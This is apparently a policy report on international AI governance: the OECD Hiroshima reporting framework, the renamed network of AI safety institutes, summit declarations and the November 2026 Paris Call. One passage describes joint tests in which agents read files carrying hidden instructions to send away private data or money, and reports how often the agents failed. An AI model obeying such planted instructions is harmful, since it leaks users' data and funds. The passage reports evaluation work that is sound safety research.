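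The OECD's checks are mostly clerical. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that the reporting organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They may privately ask for more information, but they do not assess or verify the substance of the answers. The reporting organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate. The OECD publishes every report in full, so organisations must leave out confidential information. During the 2026 pilot, the OECD estimated that a report would take three to four hours to complete.

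An organisation that commits to the code and completes the form is listed publicly under what the OECD calls the HAIP Brand. A listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation that has not reported for over a year, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts inconsistently with its report. The OECD does not actively look for inaccurate answers or inconsistent conduct, so removal on those grounds depends on somebody discovering the problem.

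The annual deadline has also been loose in practice. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI published their first reports on 15 April 2025 and their next on 2 October 2026, almost 18 months later. The OECD was revising the form for part of that time, which is a reasonable excuse for a delay, so it is not yet clear whether companies will report every year.

### Who has filed

The published totals differ because people counted at different times and sometimes included pledges. The OECD's first analysis of the reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), covered 20 organisations, and Bogen and colleagues covered 24. The table combines those figures with the publication dates on the OECD's list of reports.

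| Date | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 | First batch of published reports |
| September 2025 | 20 | Reports in the OECD's analysis, after TELUS Digital filed in May |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | Reports available to Bogen and colleagues |
| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Complete first round, after Infosys filed |
| 28 May 2026 | Over 50 | Pledges to report under version 2.0 |
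| 2 October 2026 | 31 | Reports published under version 2.0 |
| End of November 2026 | 35 | The same, after four more filings in November |

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the September 2025 paper as an analysis of all 25 first-round reports. Five of those reports came out after the paper, so this description cannot be right.

Pledges were a poor predictor of filings. Only about 20 of the more than 50 organisations that pledged to report had filed by the end of November, based on a comparison of the list of pledges published by the OECD (2026) with the list of reports. Of the 31 reports published in October, 10 came from organisations that had not pledged, including Anthropic. The OECD has extended the cut-off for the next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027, so some of the missing pledgers may still be included.

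Among frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have filed under version 2.0. Google almost certainly has too, because the one October entry without a name is American, and the entry for Google's April 2025 report also lacks a name. Cohere, a Canadian developer, filed for the first time. Amazon pledged but has not filed since October 2025. The French developer Mistral AI also pledged but has never filed. Meta and xAI have neither pledged nor filed, and no Chinese organisation appears on the list.

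Whether organisations submit reports seems to depend heavily on which government is promoting the framework. Organisations from Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, submitted nine of the first 24 reports. French organisations submitted none in the first round, but nine of the 31 published in October 2026, after France had taken over the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. No British or Italian organisation reported in either round, although both countries are in the G7.

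Nine of the 25 first-round filers, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed again by the end of November. By then all nine of their reports were more than a year old, which is a ground for delisting under the OECD's rules. The total grew despite this turnover.

### A worked example: Anthropic in April 2025

A complete report can be short. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is 10 pages long, compared with 30 for OpenAI's and 60 for Microsoft's, according to the list of submissions that Bogen and colleagues compiled.

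The section on identifying risks has eight questions. Anthropic answered seven by referring readers to its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its own website. Its answer on how it classifies risks, for example, gives only the name of a section of the Hub. It answered "yes" to the remaining question, which asks whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks.

The Hub does contain substantive information. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a tiered system for comparing models' capabilities with categories of risk, and the company's approach to protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. But the text has changed since April 2025 and now refers to SB 53, the California law on frontier developers, which the state enacted several months after Anthropic filed its report. Readers who follow the report's references therefore find newer text, and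 cannot tell from the report itself what Anthropic was doing when it filed.

On incidents, the form covers whether the organisation documents its response, shares information with others and reports publicly. Anthropic again mostly referred to the Hub. The only concrete fact it added was that, as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group), it had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. It did not say in the form whether it publishes information about incidents. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes a public form for reporting security vulnerabilities and a private bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding flaws.

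An outsider can check some of this, such as whether the reporting form exists. Anthropic also stated that its public documentation includes the results of safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and readers can look for these in the technical document that accompanies each model. They cannot find out from the report how many incident reports Anthropic received, how it resolved them, what it told other members of the forum, or whether its safeguards applied everywhere they should have. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that its filters against biological weapons had been off for those chats. No check in the OECD's process would have found such a gap.

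OpenAI put more of its answers in the form. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company says it tracks several categories of risk and scores both a model's capability and the risk that remains after safeguards. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also describes capability thresholds for severe risks. Readers can judge each company's later behaviour against these answers, although the company still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

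Companies may refer readers to other pages for practical reasons rather than to hide anything. A company that already publishes detailed safety documents has little reason to rewrite them for the OECD, and its own pages may be more current. But these references make it harder for readers to compare companies or follow one company over time. Bogen and colleagues recommended copying the relevant passages into the form, even if that meant repetition. This would at least leave a dated record.

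### Findings from the first round

Perset and Fialho Esposito found that larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing systemic and society-wide risks. Smaller developers concentrated on specific risks and shared information directly in contracts with clients, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). The OECD (2025) announced that many organisations reported doing adversarial testing and using AI tools to study how their models behave. Tools for tracing AI-generated content, such as watermarks, remained rare outside some large firms.

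Hersey (2025) reported in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that EU legislation also influenced how organisations managed AI. If so, some practices that companies present as voluntary may be preparation for a legal duty, and companies could relax them if that duty were weakened.

The OECD rightly called its findings preliminary. The 20 organisations volunteered, so they are probably more interested in risk management than the average developer. The finding about size may also partly reflect which organisations have the staff to write polished answers. Bogen and colleagues noticed that smaller developers often wrote detailed answers about testing but had little to report on governance. Telecommunications and IT companies tended to describe their existing ethics committees and security procedures and to pay limited attention to risks from frontier models.

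The main criticism of the first round is that readers could not compare the answers. Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports then available, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, 10 combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, meaning organisations that use or offer AI systems, while the rest took a mixed approach. About a third used links extensively.

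Some of this was due to the form of the questions. Many were phrased as "Does your organisation do X?", which an organisation could answer by confirming that it had a policy. On privacy, for instance, companies typically confirmed that they had rules without explaining how they removed personal details from training data. Most organisations also did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do. They described safety tests but seldom gave error rates or other results.

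Bogen and colleagues found that companies under close public scrutiny had the most capacity to give detailed answers, but sometimes gave less detail and directed readers to documents they controlled. Making reports easier to compare would help companies with strong practices stand out and would expose those with weak practices. Because filing is voluntary, the OECD can make the form more demanding only up to the point where the weaker companies stop filing. In an earlier set of interviews, companies that had filed objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports.

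Few people outside the participating companies knew the framework well. Of the 110 people working on AI who answered a survey by Bogen and colleagues, about half knew of the framework but not in detail. Even among the 17 organisations in the task force that advised on its design, fewer than half had submitted a report.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD tested a revised form in early 2026 with organisations from seven countries and launched it on 28 May, during the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. The form keeps the seven themes and still covers all 11 actions. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026), the form's main innovation is combining tick-boxes with written explanations, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and then read how each carries it out. The table compares the changes with the problems that Bogen and colleagues had described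 four months earlier.

| Problem in the first round | Response in version 2.0 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions led to answers in different forms | Tick-boxes alongside free text | Organisations can tick the same box for very different practices |
| Developers and deployers faced the same questions | Each organisation concentrates on questions that fit its role | A small consultancy and a frontier developer get the same listing |
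| Readers struggled to find comparable reports | The website allows searches by keyword, country and reporting period | It lists no search by role or size |
| Nobody independently verified the answers | No change announced | The OECD still publishes without reviewing the content |
| Few organisations gave test results | No requirement announced | Readers learn about methods more than outcomes |

The revision therefore dealt with format fairly well but hardly addressed verification. Starting with format is understandable for a voluntary scheme, because a clearer form makes reporting easier, while an audit makes it more expensive. But a neatly structured answer can look more reliable than it is.

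Organisations' answers about AI agents are the best evidence so far that the new format helps. The first version had no question about agents. Of the first 31 organisations to file under version 2.0, 26 build or deploy agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Twenty of the 26 reported specific ways to identify the risks, and 16 explained how they deal with agents in risk management over a system's lifetime. Only eight described assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach as well as the model.

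Six organisations that build or use agents reported no specific way of identifying the risks, and most did not describe an assessment of the whole system. This gap would have been hard to measure from the older reports. However, the figures cover only what organisations wrote. An organisation may assess its agents thoroughly but describe the assessment badly, or it may describe a procedure that its engineers ignore.

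### Small firms, deployers and frontier risk

The OECD announced that version 2.0 extends the framework "beyond large model developers". Deployers could already file under the first version, and a Korean school and several small consultancies did, but the OECD now actively seeks filings from deployers. The new filers include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Jus Mundi, a French legal research company.

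There is a good safety argument for including customers in the framework as well as developers. An agent's risk depends partly on what its user connects it to, and the model's developer may know nothing about those connections. One very small firm told the OECD that it checks which tools each AI system can reach and what the system could do without human action. OpenAI or Google could not supply that kind of information. Customers also need information from developers to choose between models, so a framework that includes both may help them ask each other better questions.

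Participation could become a misleading measure of success. Five of the 25 first-round filers were large American developers of frontier models, if Amazon is counted. By the end of November, 35 organisations had filed under version 2.0, but only four were in that group. A statement that most reporting organisations follow some practice may now mainly describe businesses that buy their models from other companies.

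However, widening the membership did not drive the frontier developers away. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all completed the new form, and nothing suggests that Amazon left because small firms joined. The separate roles should also allow the OECD to put harder questions to model developers without burdening users such as schools. The wider membership makes the framework a better source on how organisations use AI, but has so far done little for its coverage of frontier risk. The OECD could limit the dilution by reporting developers' answers separately in its forthcoming analysis and by asking directly about the dangers named in the code.

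### Why companies kept reporting

The framework requires little of companies, and its benefits to them do not depend on the US government's views. Bogen and colleagues found that preparing a report helped organisations clarify who was responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. A public report can also reassure business customers.

Companies with international customers have a further reason to favour a common format. Paula Goldman, who leads ethical use at Salesforce, argued in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026) that national rules that define risk differently are among the main obstacles to responsible AI. She is not a neutral source, since Salesforce contributed to version 2.0 and sells AI products. But her argument does explain why a company might keep reporting after its own government lost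 interest, because it would still have foreign customers and regulators.

EU law reduces the work of reporting under the framework, because a company can reuse evidence it prepared for the EU. The French safety organisation CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. It found that 80% of the questions concerned matters covered by the EU rules, and that 58% of those, or slightly under half of all questions, had strong or partial alignment, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026). The OECD then publishes the company's report. The framework therefore gains some of its strength from binding law, and would probably lose some if the EU weakened its rules for general-purpose models.

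The OECD's role also helped, because it already had staff who worked on AI and a website on which to publish the reports. The G7 therefore did not need to create an organisation or renew a separate mandate each year. Japan continued to promote the process after its presidency ended. In February 2026, at the time of the New Delhi summit, its communications ministry held an event on the framework with the OECD, Infosys and Microsoft. Japan also supports a Friends Group of 57 countries and one region, which adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*.

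The United States does not appear to have publicly opposed the framework, so it has not been tested against a direct American objection. The Trump administration had little cause to object, because the framework imposes no rules and its voluntary approach resembles the one American officials recommend. Because it is voluntary, the framework could not replace the legal duty to report safety test results that Trump had ended. Developers choose whether to describe their testing to the public, and they need not give any results.

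### The silence at Évian

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, less than three weeks after the launch of version 2.0, and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues found that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process. Apart from child protection, the discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

The reason for the omission is not public. The leaders may have considered a new questionnaire too technical for a summit, or negotiators may have dropped the text because it was easy to give up in negotiations with the United States. Either way, the process had lost the political attention it received in 2023 and 2024, when leaders endorsed the code and then the plan to monitor it.

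The leaders' silence did not stop the second round of reporting, although many of the organisations had pledged before the summit. The OECD received the 31 reports between June and September. By then the framework had become routine work for the OECD and the companies' policy staff, and neither needed a new statement from the leaders to continue.

Political support still matters for bringing in the missing companies. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral AI to Évian, where leaders met technology companies over lunch. Meta and Mistral had not filed by then, and still had not by the end of November. A public request from seven heads of government would have taken little effort and might have been hard for either company to refuse, particularly Mistral, which had already pledged.

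Governments could also give weight to companies' reports when they buy AI systems or fund projects, as Bogen and colleagues suggested. That would give companies a stronger reason to file and might justify asking for independent checks in return, but governments would have to want the framework to grow. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, and if recruitment depends on the host country as much as it did in France, the OECD may have to find new filers that year without much help.

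## The network of AI safety institutes and the AI summits

The United States is the most powerful participant in both the international network of AI safety institutes and the AI summits. It still belongs to the network, and its officials have attended every summit since Bletchley. But the network has moved its focus from AI safety to the science of measurement. The summits have given up much more of their original focus, moving from severe risks to economic opportunity.

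### Membership and the new name

The network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and none has left.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The change came when members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release of 9 December, attributes the new name to members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It does not identify who proposed the name. The network was following two of its leading members, Britain and the United States, which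 had both removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year.

Official statements leave little doubt that the United States stayed in the network. CAISI, the American institute, hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), released on 13 February, lists the country as a member and says the United States wants the network's technical practices to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST credits CAISI with founding the network, although the office had a different name and mission in 2024. The British institute still listed the United States as a member in July 2026.

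### Three joint tests

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, to find out whether different teams would get the same result from the same test. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they used three public benchmarks, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages. The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy to reveal much about a leading model.

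On the mathematics benchmark, Singapore at first measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. The teams compared code and transcripts, and traced the gap to how they extracted answers from the model's output and how much text they allowed it to produce. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On the reading test, the American score was almost 10 points above the British one. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. A government that compared the national results without knowing about these differences in method could have attributed the gaps to the models.

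The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and every other member except the United States took part.

The same nine members ran the third exercise, which tested AI agents. The network published the results when it met in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

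*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fraud and leakage tests. The institutes gave two agents a set of tasks and simulated tools, such as programs for reading files or sending messages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. A third group was harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting messages from a file in which one message contained a password. Two other models then evaluated each agent's reasoning and actions, and people checked the evaluations.

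The network reports that the dataset has about 1,500 tasks, but most are translations. Seah and colleagues list 158 distinct tasks, which the members used in English and eight other languages.

The agents did poorly. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the larger one passed about 57% of the tasks in its best language and the smaller one about 35%. The best rates in the earlier exercise, which used conversations, were about 99%. This comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because refusing a harmless task also counted as a failure, and some failures in the third group reflect an inability to use the tools. The judge models were also unreliable. They disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of the tasks and were too lenient in most languages.

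In the cybersecurity tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office varied the settings for two open models. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no additional successes. Faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the results may underestimate what the agents could do.

The American absence from the second exercise is hard to attribute to the Trump administration, which had been in office for only three weeks when Australia published its account. The new administration is a more plausible explanation for the absence from the third, which came out almost six months into its term, although neither account of that exercise gives a reason. For much of 2025, the United States belonged to the network but did not take part in its main practical work.

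### Whether the testing changed with the name

The network has published guidance since the renaming but has not announced a fourth joint exercise. In February 2026, members listed eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should state their objectives, report uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists five open questions. One is whether every test should start from a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Members did not settle this, partly because many capability tests do not measure risk.

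Members of the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, met again in Seoul in July, when they completed their first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not develop) and covers tests that software can grade. It explains how to define what a test measures, choose a suitable benchmark, bring out a model's full ability and check automatic grades against human ones.

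The guide leaves out several kinds of test that matter most for severe risks:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of how agents perform over long tasks
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- studies of whether a model helps a person do something harmful

In 2025, before the network was renamed, its members tested AI agents on fraud and hacking without the United States. A year later, the United States had resumed an active role, and the members' first joint guide left out these subjects.

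That sequence is probably less bad than it looks. The 2024 pilot, which the Biden administration's institute helped lead, explicitly did not aim for safety findings, so the network has been interested in method from the start. Starting a series of guides with automated tests is reasonable, because new evaluators are likely to run these first. The techniques also carry over, since an evaluator who learns to bring out a model's full ability on a mathematics test can do the same on a hacking test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) emphasizes agents among the next subjects for guidance.

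Smaller groups of members have meanwhile continued the work on risk. In June 2026, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) published a joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data in ordinary use, without an attack. The test followed up a weakness that members had noticed in the third exercise. In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership for their institutes to share information on frontier risks and coordinate evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

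The American influence on the guide is clear. The network based it most notably on draft guidance from NIST, which had noted in February that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. The other members gained useful technical material, but they also accepted a starting point that CAISI had chosen under orders to promote innovation.

### Four summits and their declarations

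The summits have no permanent secretariat or founding mandate. Each host chooses the agenda, so a host can drop what the previous one began. The table compares the four main government texts.

| Summit | Who endorsed it | Severe risks | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Signed |
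| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU at leaders' level, 27 and the EU at ministers' level | Plans for thresholds at which risks become severe | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries on the day, including China and India | Nothing concrete | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including China | Security as one of seven themes | Signed |

The Paris AI summit broke with the earlier focus on safety. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, organisers had to present companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and discussion of the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. The main programme was about investment. France announced €109 billion in private money for AI, and the EU announced a €200 billion fund.

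The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) describes the summit's declaration as a call for open, inclusive and ethical AI. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* points out that the declaration contains nothing concrete about AI risks and does not mention the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Knott also quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who complained that the declaration ignored the consensus reached at Bletchley on the risks from smarter-than-human AI.

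Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit agreement for different reasons. The British government thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Vance attacked excessive regulation and warned against working with China. The two governments also declined the summit's other two statements, on AI at work and on military AI, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. Only 26 of about 60 countries accepted the statement on military AI.

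The American refusal to sign had little to do with strong language on catastrophic risk, because the declaration had none. France had already dropped the main subject of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the United States still did not sign. Kraus notes that France began planning the summit well before Trump's election, so it probably had its own reasons for the change.

The United States did sign the declaration in New Delhi a year later. That text was voluntary and mostly covered access, economic growth, science and skills. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, so he evidently saw no conflict between that position and the declaration. The signature is weak evidence that the United States had returned to the earlier commitments, because it committed the country to so little.

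Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, about seven weeks after the UN's second Global Dialogue. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of carrying out the plans, and that the Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Switzerland wants to emphasize participation by all countries, closer links between rules, science and practical uses, and governance that works in practice. Such governance could include testing and incident reports, but the priorities announced in July did not mention severe risks.

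### What became of the Seoul company commitments

The most specific promises of the summit series came from companies. In Seoul, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The first 16 included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework in time for the Paris summit and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

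The deadline made sense because companies would have to present their work to the governments that had asked for it. But the official programme in Paris did not include the frameworks. Ministers in Seoul had also planned to develop proposals on risk thresholds before Paris, but the Paris declaration contains none, and each company still decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

The written frameworks lasted better than the governments' interest in them. The International AI Safety Report counted 12 companies with frameworks in 2025, which suggests that many signatories delivered at least a document. California's law also now prevents the companies it covers from dropping their frameworks just because the summits have turned to other topics. The promise not to deploy is harder to check. A company can keep it by raising a threshold or by judging its safeguards good enough, and the summits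 have created no body to examine that judgement.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on frontier AI in Paris, with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers taking part by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed it, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the list in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) matches that count. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.

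The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list, for a total of nine governments. It names only nine companies, because it no longer includes Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the matters that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not.

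Britain's signature partly reverses its refusal of February 2025. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, doesn't mention signing, so the decision may have come late. France also changed its position. On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of advanced AI, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France was not among them. Seven weeks later, Macron's declaration cited that appeal with approval.

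The Paris Call brings back subjects that the 2025 summit left out, including cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating models, hold developers responsible for their part in AI safety, and share information about serious incidents. The table compares the Call with what companies promised in Seoul.

| | Seoul company commitments | Paris Call |
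|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, later 20 | 10, then 9 |
| Deadline | Frameworks due by the next summit | None |
| Risk limits | Each company sets thresholds and does not deploy models that exceed them | None |
| Outside evaluation | Companies consider the results as appropriate | Companies support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | No separate promise | Companies can shut down models they control, including during training and internal use |
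| Governments | Not party to the commitments | Publish non-sensitive test results and protect whistleblowers |

The Paris Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments on risk limits and deadlines. CeSIA, the French safety organisation, complained that it lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc. It is stronger on internal use, which matters because developers now have models more capable than those they release. The governments' promises are also new. The Dutch text commits signatories to publishing the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to creating a shared public collection. Outsiders would learn much more from this than from CAISI's bare count of evaluations, but nobody set a date for it.

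In one of the strongest sentences, the companies promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have set or recognised. How much this requires depends on the authority. A company in the EU already has legal duties under the AI Act, but an American company committed to very little at the federal level because the US government has no compulsory safety standard for frontier models.

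Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were the only five of the original 16 Seoul companies to sign the Call. Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI were among those that did not. The US and Chinese governments did not join either, although Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the meeting. The Call partly restored what the wider summits had dropped by putting severe risks back into a joint text by governments and companies. But it covered a smaller group of frontier developers and lacked a date and a limit, the two elements that had made the Seoul promises easy to check.

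Leading American companies that wanted to sign did so even though the US government did not join. An advantage of inviting companies as parties in their own right is that they can join an international promise their government has declined, unless it forbids them. But their competitors can also easily stay away, because no government with authority over them has asked them to join.

### The price of keeping the United States

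The United States was worth keeping in the network. CAISI's access to unreleased models gives its staff practical experience that few other institutes have, and the network based its first guide on CAISI's draft guidance. To keep the United States in, the other members accepted a narrower common subject and a name acceptable to Washington, much as the German Marshall Fund had advised Europeans to do. These concessions were tolerable because the network produces methods. Any member can use a method on its own to study a risk that the Americans would rather not discuss, or continue the work with one or two partners, as Singapore and South Korea did.

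A summit has less room for such a bargain because its declaration is most of what it produces. If the hosts remove the difficult parts to gain signatures, participants are left with no technical work to use elsewhere. The New Delhi declaration has American and Chinese support but almost no content on severe risks. The 2025 Paris declaration was worse on both counts, since it had dropped the summits' original purpose and still lacked the American signature. Weakening a text does not reliably persuade a reluctant government to sign, particularly one that objects to international rules in general.

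The Paris Call made the opposite choice and has fewer members as a result. Its signatories can agree on incident reports among themselves, but they cannot require Google to submit a model for testing or the US government to share what CAISI finds.

Governments may be able to work without the United States on some things and with it on others. The Paris Call gives the network a role in making evaluations comparable, so a political group without the United States would rely on a technical group that includes it. This division protects the Call's stronger text from an American objection while keeping access to American expertise. Its weak point, so far untested, is that the signatories would need the network's members to agree on any common tests for loss of control. CAISI takes part in the network and is instructed to advocate for American interests.

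Britain will face the same choice in a larger forum, the G20 group of major economies, whose presidency it holds in 2027. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. The G20 includes the United States and China and works by consensus, so Britain may have to soften the independent checks to get a text from the whole group, or keep them and collect signatures from willing governments, as Macron did. The AI Security Institute is due to set out standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, so the other governments will have specific proposals to accept or refuse.

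## What happens to international bodies when a powerful state withdraws

No AI body has yet gone much more than a year without a powerful former member, so evidence on the longer-term effects must come from older organisations. Most of them survived when a powerful state left, though many organisations survive without achieving much. The closest parallel to the AI reviews is the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, which the United States decided in January 2026 to leave. American scientists still work on its reports, but other governments have not fully replaced the lost American funding.

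### How often organisations die

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) is the most direct test of whether withdrawals cause international organisations to die. It covers 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. An organisation counted as dead if its membership fell below three states, it held no plenary meeting for ten years, or its secretariat closed. By that standard, 136 died, about a quarter.

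Some researchers do not count an international organisation as dead if another absorbed or replaced it, as the World Trade Organization replaced an earlier trade agreement in 1995. This choice greatly affects the number of deaths recorded. A separate count that treats mergers and replacements as deaths finds that 218 of 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, or 39%, had died by 2015, at an average age of 23 years. Large organisations die less often, but *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) still identifies 21 cases since 1815.

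Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that only 7% of these deaths came after any member had withdrawn, and that about 13% of withdrawals were followed by the organisation's death in any later year. After allowing for an organisation's region, purpose and size, they found that neither a single withdrawal nor a larger number of them had a statistically clear effect on the risk of death in the following year.

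This is less reassuring than it sounds. The estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals occurred in only 1.4% of the yearly observations. It is compatible with a risk anywhere from less than half as high to six times as high after a withdrawal.

Membership size and subject predicted survival more clearly. Organisations with more members were less likely to die, and technical or scientific ones had about half the yearly risk of economic ones. Earlier research had found that young organisations were more likely to die, and about half of the 218 deaths came within 20 years of founding. The AI bodies' technical subject therefore favours survival, but they are still young enough to be at higher risk.

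### When a founder or a rich member leaves

An international organisation's estimated risk of death was about five times as high after a founding member withdrew. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a founder's departure reduces an organisation's legitimacy, but they accept that it may be a symptom of decline. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, declined to join its renewed agreement in 1982. New technology had already reduced demand for tin, and producers outside the council were oversupplying the market. The council died in 1990 and would probably have failed even if both founders had joined.

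More surprisingly, the departure of an economically powerful member was associated with a lower risk of an organisation's death. Of 51 organisations that lost such a member, 44 survived and five died. The proposed explanation is that the remaining members unite or carry out reforms, or that the powerful state returns.

Losing a rich member may not actually help an organisation survive. The estimated risk of an organisation dying after such a departure is practically zero, probably because none in the sample died the following year. With so few cases, that could be chance. The definition of "powerful" also included any state among an organisation's three largest economies, so in a small body it could be a fairly poor country.

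The two researchers found that organisations tended to survive longer when the withdrawing state later returned, and had a somewhat higher risk of ceasing to exist when the withdrawal was permanent. But a state can rejoin only an organisation that still exists, so returns would be associated with survival even if they did nothing to cause it.

Most international organisations have survived American withdrawal. By the same count, the United States withdrew from 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, rejoined six, and none of the 12 died. The article contradicts this elsewhere by listing the Tin Council as an organisation that died after an American exit, but one such case would not change the overall pattern.

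*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 and finds that about half of the states that withdrew eventually rejoined. Returning can take a long time. The paper reports that the United States announced its departure from UNESCO in 1983 and came back in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026.

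*After Exit*, a book on American withdrawals, argues that an institution is more likely to hold up if other actors are willing to lead and have the resources to do it. This explanation is more useful than an average across hundreds of organisations because we can observe in each case who starts paying and organising after the powerful state leaves.

### Organisations that exist without functioning

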